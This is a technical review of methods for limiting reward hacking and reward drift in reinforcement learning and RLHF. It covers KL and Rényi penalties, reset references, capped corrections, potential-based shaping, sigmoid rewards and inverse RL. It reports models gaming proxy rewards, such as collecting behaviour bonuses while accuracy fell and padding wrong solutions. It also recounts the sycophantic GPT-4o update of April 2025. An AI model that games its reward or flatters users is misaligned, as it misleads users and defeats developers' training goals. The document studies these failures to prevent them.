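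Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weight falls to zero. However, they acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

Their tests on two open reward models mostly found light tails. They also searched for the token sequences that the larger model scored highest. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of outputs would have required 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are evidence against the catastrophe in those models, although the researchers note that future reward functions may have heavier tails. Even with a heavy tail, the theorem proves only that bad policies with high proxy reward and low divergence exist,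 and training may produce different policies.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average ratio of new to old probability, taken over the new policy's outputs. As the table's last column shows, the order-2 divergence produced by the trick above grows as the scores become more extreme. The paper proves that capping Rényi divergence limits the average reward for a family of heavy-tailed distributions that includes the one used here. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards better aligned than a KL penalty did.

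A reward update can change the tail, so a test that finds light tails in one version doesn't show that the next version will have them. A hard cap on the reward rules out unlimited scores in every version, provided no update can raise the cap, but many bad outputs could still score just below it. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which studies selecting among a model's outputs with a capped reward, treats the density of outputs near the maximum as the relevant tail.

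### References that move

In the worked case, a penalty weight of 2 held the exploit at 8% of outputs. If the developers make that policy the new reference and train again with the same reward and weight, the exploit's odds rise by another factor of 90. It then makes up 89% of outputs, exactly as if they had trained once with a weight of 1. A third round raises it to 99.9%.

Ackermann and colleagues show that k rounds at weight β, with the reference policy reset after each, have the same optimum as one round at weight β/k. This follows from substituting each round's optimum into the next. The divergence measured at each step can hide this compounding. In the worked case, it is 0.29 nats for the first step and 1.88 for the second, but the policy ends up 5.80 nats from where it started. Keeping each step small therefore does not limit how far the policy moves in total. The same compounding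 caused the collapse that Chen and colleagues found when each round's policy became the next reference.

Developers reset references anyway, because doing so often improves results. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that in long training runs the penalty could come to dominate the objective and nearly stop learning. Its remedy was to reset the reference periodically to a recent policy. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) added moving references to methods that learn directly from comparisons. The reference either jumps to the current policy at fixed intervals or blends in some of that policy's parameters at every step. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, this raised Direct Preference Optimization's length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark from 18% to about 27%. At the same distance from the original model, policies trained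 with moving references also scored higher on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and lowering the penalty weight alone did not reproduce the gain. But the best policies had moved further from the original model, and GPT-4 judged them, so an exploit that also fooled GPT-4 would have counted as an improvement.

Ackermann and colleagues got a similar result with a gold reward model. On a summarisation task, resetting the reference raised a small model's win rate from 62% to 78%, even though the formula gives the same optimum for a single run with a lighter penalty. They attribute the difference to the training path, which reaches flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate. In their tests on general instructions, however, resets helped the smallest of three models slightly and hurt the other two.

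Other methods move the reference gradually. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a running average of the policy's past parameters as the reference. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) also uses a running average, then merges several separately trained policies and moves the result part of the way back towards the model that began the round. The next round starts from this blend, so the step back shortens each round's move but doesn't limit the total movement across rounds.

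*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) proposes penalising distance from both the initial and the current policy, which can limit how far the policy moves in total. Suppose the penalty weight of 2 is split equally between the two. The penalty for distance from the current policy slows each step but vanishes once the policy stops moving, so of the two penalties, only the one for distance from the initial policy affects the final result. In the worked case, the exploit rises over several rounds towards, but not above, 89%, the level for a fixed reference with weight 1.

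The three arrangements differ most when the reward changes. With resets, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π₀ exp((r₁ + … + rₖ)/β), where r₁ to rₖ are the successive reward functions. Every reward function used in training therefore still affects the policy, including the faulty ones. The table shows the exploit over three rounds, first with the faulty reward left in place and then with an update after round 1 that cuts the exploit's score from 10 to 0.

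| Reference | Round 1 | Round 2, still faulty | Round 3, still faulty | Round 2, corrected | Round 3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8% | 8% | 8% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Reset every round | 8% | 89% | 99.9% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Half fixed, half reset | 8% | 46% | 72% | 0.6% | 0.15% |

With resets, it takes nine corrected rounds to return the exploit to its original rate of one in a thousand. Delaying a correction therefore does much more harm than it would with a fixed reference. Resets also preserve good behaviour when a reward function becomes uninformative, whereas a fixed reference pulls the policy back to its starting point. Some developers discard the effects of earlier rounds by restarting each round from the base policy. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum every time, which real runs only approximate.

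### Limits on the states a policy reaches

A KL penalty in ordinary RLHF compares the probabilities of actions. In a task with many steps, small changes in action can add up to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each moment, so its actions look similar, but the patient's blood glucose goes far outside the healthy range.

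They propose limiting changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. They measure the change with the χ² divergence, which is the average ratio of new frequency to old, taken over the states and actions that the new policy visits, minus one. The divergence is 999 when the rare exploit from the worked case becomes the only behaviour, and 4 when the flattery becomes universal. The corresponding KL divergences were 6.9 and 1.6 nats. The χ² divergence is thus much better at stopping rare exploits, but it still penalises common bad behaviour only lightly.

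Their main theorem gives a guarantee in terms of ρ, the correlation between proxy and true reward across the base policy's behaviour. It holds for any ρ above zero, as long as the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the base policy's rewards. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the χ² divergence is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If the divergence is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide a general guarantee of this kind.

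Their experiments support the distinction. The table gives the true reward for each method at its best penalty weight in two of the simulations. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Training method | Glucose control | Traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 |
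| χ² penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 |

For glucose, the action penalty prevented disaster but didn't improve on the base policy, while the occupancy penalty achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did. For traffic, the two penalties' results were much closer. Choosing the best penalty weight required the true reward, which developers normally don't have. Occupancy is also harder to compute, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's and estimated the divergence from its output.

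In a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the whole reply counts as one action, so limits on actions and on occupancy are the same. They differ when a language model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its earlier actions determine the inputs it receives later. In the single-reply setting, Laidlaw and colleagues still found a small advantage for χ² over KL, with gold scores of 16.94 for χ², 16.81 for KL and 16.37 for the base policy.

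Changing the reward function may change ρ, so developers need to recalculate the guarantee after each update. If an update lowers ρ from 0.8 to 0.5, the deduction for the same divergence grows from 0.6 to 0.87 standard deviations. ρ is fairly easy to monitor if the base policy stays fixed. Developers can have people score one sample of the base policy's behaviour, then test every new reward function against those scores before training on it. The test covers only behaviour that the base policy already shows, and it works only if the scores reflect what people want. If the base policy also changes, developers need a new sample and new human scores each time.

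## Limits on the size and form of reward corrections

Limiting the policy doesn't restrict how the reward function can change. Developers can also keep a base reward fixed, confine all updates to a correction added to it, and limit that correction's size or form. A tight enough cap on size guarantees that every update preserves most of the base reward's value. A rule about form can guarantee that the best policy doesn't change at all. Both guarantees also preserve the base reward's mistakes.

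### A fixed base and a small correction

The reward at each step is R₀ + g, where R₀ is fixed and the learned correction g always lies between −c and c. A policy's value is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. A correction of c at every step adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to a policy's value, so the learned correction can change any policy's value by at most that much.

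Let V₀ be value under the base reward and V be value under the sum. Let π₀ be the best policy for the base and π₁ the best for the sum. Then

V₀(π₁) ≥ V(π₁) − c/(1 − γ) ≥ V(π₀) − c/(1 − γ) ≥ V₀(π₀) − 2c/(1 − γ)

The outer steps replace one reward with the other, and the middle step holds because π₁ is the best policy for the sum. Training on the corrected reward therefore lowers the base value by at most 2c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 2.

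No better bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose a policy chooses once between two options, and one gives 0.2 more reward at every step from then on. A correction that lowers the better option's reward by 0.1 per step and raises the worse one's by 0.1 makes them tie, and a policy that then picks the worse one loses 0.2 per step, or 2 in total.

The bound holds after any number of updates, whatever data produced them, as long as c measures the distance from R₀ and not from the latest version. If training stops short of the best policy, the shortfall is added to the loss.

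Whether a loss of 2 matters depends on the total base value available. If R₀ gives between 0 and 1 at every step, the total can reach 10, and the bound guarantees that most of that maximum is kept. If R₀ gives a single point for finishing a task, the total never exceeds 1, and the bound allows all of it to be lost. The bound is weaker for long tasks. At γ = 0.99, the same correction could reduce base value by 20, and c would have to be below 0.005 for the bound to rule out losing the whole point on a one-point task. Capping the correction's total over a whole task instead limits the loss to at most twice the cap for any γ. For a chatbot that gives one scored reply, the maximum loss is only 2c.

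*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) derives a bound with the same 1/(1 − γ) factor from the average gap between two reward functions, which is easier to estimate than the largest gap. However, the bound also includes a multiplier that grows when a policy often does things that were rare in the sample used for the average, as policies that find exploits tend to do.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, trained robots with a base reward plus a capped correction. The base reward was an engineer's guess, code written by GPT-5 or a reward inferred from demonstrations. They rescaled it to a standard deviation of 1, learned the correction from comparisons, and kept the correction between −1 and 1. On eight simulated tasks, this beat learning the whole reward from comparisons. On a button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward inferred from demonstrations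 stalled at 20% success, while keeping that reward fixed and adding a correction reached 100%.

This is good evidence that a fixed base speeds up learning, but weak evidence that the cap prevents drift. In the main simulations, a program that knew the true reward supplied the comparisons, so there was nothing to make the feedback drift. The cap was also very loose. At γ = 0.99, a correction of one standard deviation per step allows a loss of 200 standard deviations. Cao and colleagues report that their method handled even base rewards whose meaning they had reversed, so the correction was large enough to overrule the base.

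### Corrections in the right places

A uniform cap on corrections works poorly against reward hacking, because a proxy reward is often about right in most situations and very wrong in a few. If an exploit scores 10 and should score 0, the cap must allow a correction of −10, and it then allows corrections that large in every other situation too.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* restricts where the correction acts. Its method fits the correction to people's preferences between behaviour from the newly trained policy and behaviour from a reference policy. If the original proxy ranked a pair of behaviours correctly, a penalty pushes the correction towards zero on both. If the proxy ranked them wrongly, the penalty applies only to the preferred behaviour, so the method mostly lowers the score of the worse behaviour instead of raising the score of the better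 one.

The researchers tested this in four simulations, including the glucose and traffic tasks from the previous section, with preferences generated from the true reward. It matched or beat every alternative in all four. Cao and colleagues' method struggled to learn a useful correction even with many comparisons. Removing the two penalties made training less stable, and the updated reward sometimes favoured poor actions that the reference policy had taken. On the glucose task, training for longer than the researchers did while repairing the reward eventually damaged performance.

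These penalties fade from round to round so that the method can still fix a proxy with other kinds of error. They guide early corrections but set no permanent bound. A permanent version could let updates lower rewards but never raise them. No behaviour could then earn more than R₀ gives it, so an update couldn't create a new way to get a high score. Updates could still make the reward uninformative by lowering the reward for good behaviour to that of bad behaviour.

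When one ranking matters most, such as correct solutions above wrong ones, developers can size the correction to preserve it. *Cliff* (2026) gives a wrong solution partial credit for the steps before its first mistake, so a long wrong solution could collect a lot of credit. Correct solutions were about 30% of the maximum length. If each valid word of a wrong solution receives less than 0.3 times the credit of a word in a correct one, even the longest wrong solution scores lower than a correct solution of that length. *Cliff* set the partial credit to zero in its main experiments because the credit would have had to be tiny to remove every incentive to pad.

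*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on training language models with reinforcement learning, recommends giving bonuses for desirable behaviours only when the answer is correct. In one of its runs, the reward included separate bonuses for such behaviours, and the model learned to collect them without getting more answers right. The total reward rose while accuracy fell. The book argues that changing the reward weights would only have moved the exploit. If the bonuses require a correct answer, no update to them can raise the reward for a wrong one. But this protection depends on the test of correctness, and for open-ended questions that test may be another reward model.

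### Potential-based shaping

Bonuses for progress can backfire. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus in 1999 that rules this out. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually expresses how promising the state looks. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

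F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by entering a promising state and pays the gain back on leaving it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent passes through states with potentials 2, 5, 4 and 0. The three bonuses are 2.5, −1.4 and −4. After discounting they become 2.5, −1.26 and −3.24, which add up to −2, or minus the potential of the first state. This happens on every path, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

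(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change where it starts, so the bonuses shift the value of every policy by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best however large the potentials are. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that the ordering of all policies by return also stays the same.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the result to potentials that change during training. The bonus becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in each state. The potentials still cancel in the sum, as long as the value subtracted on leaving a state is the value added on arrival. Suppose γ is 1 and a state's potential drops from 5 to 3 while the agent is there. A program that looks up the potential again on departure subtracts only 3, and the agent keeps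 2 points for the visit.

One test of the theorem used potentials that never converged. An agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, and each state it entered received a random potential. In one version the potentials ranged from 0 to 50, and in another they tended to be higher farther from the goal. In 100 runs of each version, the agents still learned the 41-step route, although more slowly than agents without a bonus.

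*Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential based on the predicted length of a language model's reply, recommends keeping the potential fixed because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes along with the policy. Devlin and Kudenko's proof does cover a changing potential, but only for bonuses that keep the exact form above. Small departures from this form can change which behaviour is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks that end, every final state must have potential zero. Otherwise the agent keeps the final state's potential as a bonus for ending there. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a one-time milestone bonus can also change which behaviour is best, and that a bonus on every step can reward an agent for delaying the end.

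This guards against drift, because updates can change the potentials any number of times and by any amount without making behaviour that earned little under R₀ the best policy. But the same cancellation prevents any update from repairing R₀. If an exploit earns three points more than honest work under R₀, it also earns three points more under the shaped reward. For a chatbot, the prompt is the starting state and the finished reply is a final state with potential zero, so every reply to the same prompt receives the same total correction.

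A potential can still change how the agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a fixed potential has the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates of how good its actions are. Good estimates speed up learning, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) cautions that bad ones can slow it without limit, which matters because real training stops after a finite time. The guarantee is also weaker when several agents learn together, because shaping preserves the set of stable outcomes (Nash equilibria) but can change which of them the agents reach.

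Developers could combine the two kinds of limit by using an unrestricted potential for advice about how to make progress and a separate, tightly capped correction for changes to what counts as success. Someone would still have to decide which errors in R₀ deserve a large correction.

### Capped rewards

A cap can also apply to the final reward instead of the correction. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. Their method scores the policy's reply and a reply from the reference policy with the same reward model, then uses

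reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r and r_ref are the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the policy's reply to the reference reply. By default they average it over ten reference replies, though one worked about as well.

A reply that ties with the reference earns 0.5. A lead of one point earns 0.73, a lead of four earns 0.982 and a lead of five earns 0.993. The first point of lead adds 0.23 and the fifth only 0.011. The policy therefore has a strong signal to learn from early in training, when most replies score close to the reference, and later gains little from pushing scores to extremes.

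Fu and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. After one pass through the training data, another model compared the trained model's replies with those of the starting model. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | Reply length relative to the starting model |
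|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the reference | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Clipping capped the reward but failed completely, probably because the cap depended on the running average and so rose with the policy's scores. Rescaling, which also used moving bounds, did well for one pass through the data, but its win rate fell during a second pass, while the sigmoid's stayed high. A fixed cap on the raw score also reduced hacking. So when a reward function keeps changing, the rule that sets the cap must not depend on the scores it limits.

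The sigmoid slows reward hacking but doesn't remove the incentive for it. Fu and colleagues found that the reward tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. A reward of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, where the curve still has 64% of its maximum slope. The policy can still earn up to another 0.2 above that point, where the reward is less reliable.

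A cap also gives the KL penalty the bounded reward range it lacked. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reference policy is fixed, the optimal policy can multiply the odds between two replies by at most exp(1/β), where β is the penalty weight. At β = 0.25 the factor is 55, so an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a thousand replies can't exceed about 5% of replies, however the updates change the reward model. Rare good replies are limited in the same way. With a light penalty, the limit is too loose to matter. Fu and colleagues used a weight of 0.005, which gives a factor of exp(200), so the protection in their experiments must have come from how training proceeded rather than from the policy it would eventually have reached.

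Near the cap, the reward no longer separates good replies from excellent ones. If training has raised every reply's lead to six points or more, all rewards lie between 0.9975 and 1. Fu and colleagues treat this levelling-off as a signal to stop training. A developer who wants to continue could take new reference replies from the improved policy. The reward would then distinguish between replies again, but its scale would shift as the policy changed, as it did in the clipping experiment.

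Some training algorithms undo the cap. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares several replies to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If there are two replies, rewards of 0.982 and 0.993 therefore produce almost the same training signal as rewards of 0.50 and 0.73. This may help explain why the sigmoid did less for GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell from 68% to 52% on raw scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. With a Qwen model, the raw reward did slightly better, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues instead suggest that the sigmoid mainly stabilises the critic, a network that predicts future reward in PPO and that GRPO doesn't use. They also acknowledge that the method barely improves the best model reached during training. Its main benefit is that it delays overoptimisation.

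### Rewards with a set point

The brain adjusts the weight of food's reward, rather than capping it, to keep energy within a healthy range, so food is very rewarding to a hungry animal and much less so to a full one. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on AI safety, proposes similar control loops for trained systems. An objective would gain weight when the system fell short of a target and lose weight once it reached the target. According to the essay, such objectives would probably be safer than ones that a system maximises without end.

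The biological part is well supported. Animals regulate food intake by feedback, and insects do so without a cortex. The essay describes an experiment by Morrison and Berridge in which animals that had always avoided very salty water sought it out the first time they were short of salt, before they had any chance to learn that it had become rewarding. How brains do this is still disputed. The essay favours a simple learning mechanism that allows rewards to be reweighted, while a commenter attributes the result to the animals imagining the outcome.

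The essay's mathematical argument starts from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards exactly equals the same weighted sum of their separate values. An agent that has learned the value of its actions for food and for water can therefore recompute their combined value as soon as the weights change. The best policy also changes with the weights, so choosing actions by the recomputed values improves on the old policy but doesn't always give the best one. The essay cites work on a restricted class of problems in which policies themselves combine exactly, and suggests that large neural networks may come close to this, though it calls the evidence at large scale speculative. One commenter objects with the example of a driver who may turn left or right but should not steer somewhere in between.

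Another comment points out that a reward whose weight depends on hunger is a fixed reward function with hunger as one of its inputs. If the set point and the rule for adjusting the weight stay fixed, no part of the reward function is learned, so it can't drift. It can still be exploited through the measurement of hunger. The essay concedes that people sometimes defeat their own control loops by tampering with the signals, and that many would probably remove the loops if they could.

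*IR³* (2026) proposes splitting a language model's estimated reward into a part that reflects wanted qualities and a part that reflects hacking, and setting a ceiling on the average of the hacking part. A penalty weight rises while the average is above the ceiling and falls while it is below, which the paper compares to a thermostat. Suppose the ceiling is 0.05, the measured average is 0.25, and each round adds twice the excess to the weight. The weight then grows by 0.4 per round for as long as the average stays at 0.25. But if the policy switches to an exploit that the estimate misses, the measured average can fall below the ceiling, which lowers the weight when it should rise.

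### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a test case for these limits. OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that their relative weights shape the result. OpenAI believes that adding user ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data, reduced the relative influence of the signal that had limited flattery.

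The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how a useful signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, and the ratings score the flattering reply 0.9 points higher. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply still leads by 0.14. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.12. The order reverses at about 31%, even if both signals stay the same.

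Several of these limits would probably not have prevented the sycophancy in OpenAI's model. A KL penalty does little to stop flattery because flattery is already common in the reference policy. A sigmoid cap restrains extreme scores, but flattering responses can outscore others without them. A set point needs a measure of sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch tests lacked. Potential-based shaping would have prevented the change in preference, but it would also have discarded useful information from the ratings, including thumbs-down ratings, which usually indicate a real problem.

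A cap on the size of the correction is the best candidate. In the example, a total correction of less than 0.2 points per reply could not have reversed the 0.4-point preference for honesty. The cap would have to apply to all the reward changes combined, because three corrections of up to 0.1 points per reply are each harmless alone but can reverse the preference together. Even then, it wouldn't have covered the changes to memory and data, which aren't part of the reward function.

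Choosing the cap requires knowing which preferences to protect and how large they are. An easier check is to score a fixed set of reply pairs with the old and new reward functions before training, and have people examine every pair whose order has reversed. This can reveal sycophancy that nobody suspected in advance, provided that some of the pairs contain it. The examiners need a standard other than user approval, which was misleading in the trial.

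OpenAI's expert testers had applied such a standard, but the company let the trial's good results outweigh their doubts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in feedback, which means changing the reward again. In its fuller account, OpenAI also changed who can stop a release and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the numbers look good.

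## Limits on how far one reward update may move

A cap measured from the original reward function preserves that function's mistakes, because no number of updates can exceed it. Developers can instead limit how far each update moves from the previous version. The reward function can then change completely in the long run, but only in small steps, which gives an overseer time to inspect them. The most developed method of this kind comes from work on simulated robots, where the reward is learned from demonstrations.

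### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains an expert's recorded behaviour. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how much that reward function may change at each update. Its theoretical method, Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO), assumes a policy that maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Such a policy prefers well-rewarded actions but sometimes takes others.

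TRRO judges a reward function r by its log-likelihood ℓ(r), the log-probability that the best policy for r gives to the expert's actions, added up over time with later steps discounted. This equals

ℓ(r) = J(π_E, r) − J(π_r, r)

where J is total discounted reward, π_E is the expert and π_r is the best policy for r. (For learned policies, J includes the entropy bonus.) The likelihood is high if the expert's behaviour earns almost as much under r as the best policy does.

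Computing ℓ exactly means training a new policy for every candidate reward function. TRRO avoids this with a surrogate that keeps the old policy:

surrogate(r) = J(π_E, r) − J(π_old, r)

At the old reward function, the surrogate has the same value and slope as the true likelihood. Further away, it overestimates the likelihood because it does not account for how the policy would respond to the new reward.

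Suppose an expert choosing between two options picks A over B 90% of the time. The old reward function gives both options zero, so the old policy picks each half the time. An update raises A's reward by x and lowers B's by x. The surrogate rises by 0.8x, however large x becomes. The true log-likelihood rises from −0.69 to a peak of −0.33 at x = 1.1, where the policy also picks A 90% of the time. Past x = 3.5, the log-likelihood is lower than at the start, because the policy almost never picks B and the expert picks it 10% of the time.

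### A penalty that is too strong

Theorem 3 of the paper bounds the surrogate's error. Let ε be the largest change in reward for any state and action. Then

ℓ(new) ≥ surrogate(new) − Cε

C = 2N/(1 − γ)² + [(5 − γ)NR + (2 + γ − γ²)N log N]/(1 − γ)⁴

where N is the number of actions, R is the largest reward in absolute terms and γ is the discount factor. Each update chooses the reward function that makes the right-hand side of the inequality as large as possible. Keeping the old reward function is always an option, and it gives exactly ℓ(old), so the likelihood can never fall from one update to the next.

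With four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, the first term of C is 800 and the second is about 279,900, so C is roughly 280,000. Raising γ to 0.99 increases C to 2.7 billion.

A penalty this strong stops all learning. If no reward changes by more than ε, the expert's total and the old policy's total each change by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the surrogate can rise by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 20ε, while the penalty is 280,000ε, so the best choice is ε = 0. The same is true for any number of actions and any discount factor, because the first term of C alone is larger than 2/(1 − γ). The exact procedure therefore never makes the fit worse, but only because it never changes the reward function. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search needs widening if the old reward function is already a local maximum, but they don't mention that this is always the case.

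*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which inspired TRRO, doesn't have this problem. It uses the same kind of argument to limit changes in a policy while the reward stays fixed. Its penalty grows with the square of the change in the policy's probabilities, while the expected gain grows in proportion to the change. The gain therefore exceeds the penalty for a small enough step whenever the surrogate has a nonzero slope. TRRO's penalty is proportional to the change in reward, so a smaller step reduces the gain and the penalty in the same proportion.

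For a single choice, a squared penalty of ε²/2 is also valid. In the example with A and B, maximising 0.8x − x²/2 gives x = 0.8. This one step raises the likelihood from −0.69 to −0.34, close to the peak. The weakness is therefore in the form of TRRO's bound, and limiting reward updates can still work.

### The practical algorithm

Schulman and colleagues found that their own theoretical constant led to very small steps, and replaced the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence. Chen and colleagues made a similar compromise in Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO). It replaces C with an adjustable coefficient μ. It also replaces the largest change with a distance measured on sampled pairs of states and actions, which is the square root of the summed squared changes in reward. PIRO repeats four steps:

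1. Train the policy briefly on the current reward function with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that includes an entropy bonus.
2. Sample states and actions from the demonstrations and from the policy's own behaviour.
3. Adjust the reward function by gradient steps that raise the surrogate minus μ times the distance.
4. Multiply μ by 1.5 if the distance exceeded 0.75, or divide μ by 1.5 if the distance was below 0.33.

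These are the settings for the main experiments. The last step keeps the reward function moving at a chosen speed, whether or not that speed is low enough for the surrogate to be accurate. The distance also allows large changes to individual rewards. Over 400 sampled pairs, a distance of 0.5 can mean that every reward changed by 0.025, or that one changed by 0.5 and the rest stayed the same.

On CartPole, a simple balancing task, PIRO reached a return of 314 with the adaptive coefficient and 19 with the theoretical one. The main comparison covered nine simulated robot tasks and up to twelve other methods, with a single expert recording for every task except pen handling. The table shows average returns over five runs for seven of these tasks.

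| Task | Expert | Best other method | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,266 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,362 |
| Large ant maze | 11.5 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| Robot hand with pen | 1,063 | 44 | 254 |

PIRO did best on eight of the nine tasks, but two older methods beat it on Hopper. PIRO also beat ML-IRL, the most similar method, on all nine. ML-IRL alternates between policy and reward updates in the same way, but uses steadily shrinking steps and no distance penalty.

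It is unclear how much the penalty contributed. The listed settings allow one gradient step on the reward function per round. That step starts from the old reward function, where the distance is zero, so there is not yet any deviation for the penalty to correct. If the runs used the settings as listed, the penalty did little. Varying the target distance between 0.1 and 1 also made little difference to the results.

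### What the guarantee covers

Even in theory, TRRO guarantees only that the reward function's fit to a fixed set of demonstrations never gets worse, and only if every policy is exactly optimal for its reward. This gives some protection against drift. For example, if every state has four actions, a constant reward function leads to random choices and a log-likelihood of −1.39 per decision. Once the reward function fits the demonstrations better than that, no later update can make it constant.

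An update that improves the reward function's fit to the demonstrations can still leave it exploitable. The log-likelihood adds up many decisions, so an improvement at one can outweigh damage at another. For example, an update could raise the log-likelihood by 0.3 in one state while raising the chance of an exploit elsewhere from 1% to 10%, which lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.1. Real training also stops short of the optimal policy, so a reward function may seem to fit well only because the policy hasn't yet found the behaviour that the function scores too highly. And if the demonstrations are poor, a better fit to them makes the reward function worse.

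Small reward changes also limit how much the policy changes. As a step towards their theorem, Chen and colleagues prove that for policies that maximise reward plus entropy, changing the rewards by at most ε changes the log-probability of any action by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.2, so no action becomes more than about 1.22 times as likely.

For a chatbot that gives one scored reply under a KL penalty of weight β, the corresponding limit is 2ε/β. A small reward step therefore means a small policy step only if β is large enough, and otherwise the sudden jumps described earlier can still happen.

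### Letting the policy set the pace

A later method, from *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026), sets the size of each reward update by how far the policy can follow it. The method first makes a provisional update with step size s, moving the reward towards behaviour more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's own runs. It then trains the policy on the provisional reward, keeping the policy within a KL limit of the previous one. If the policy reaches that limit, the method shortens the reward step to s/(1 + η), where η measures how strongly the limit constrained the policy. With s = 0.1 and η = 4, the final step is 0.02.

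The correction works because, when policies maximise reward plus entropy, the best policy within the KL limit for the large update is also the best policy overall for the smaller one. Policy and reward function therefore stay matched after every round, without training a policy to its optimum each time. In theory, every round also brings the policy's behaviour closer to the expert's. The researchers acknowledge that the theory doesn't carry over perfectly to neural networks. A very loose limit can stop the method from converging, and a very tight one can make it prohibitively slow.

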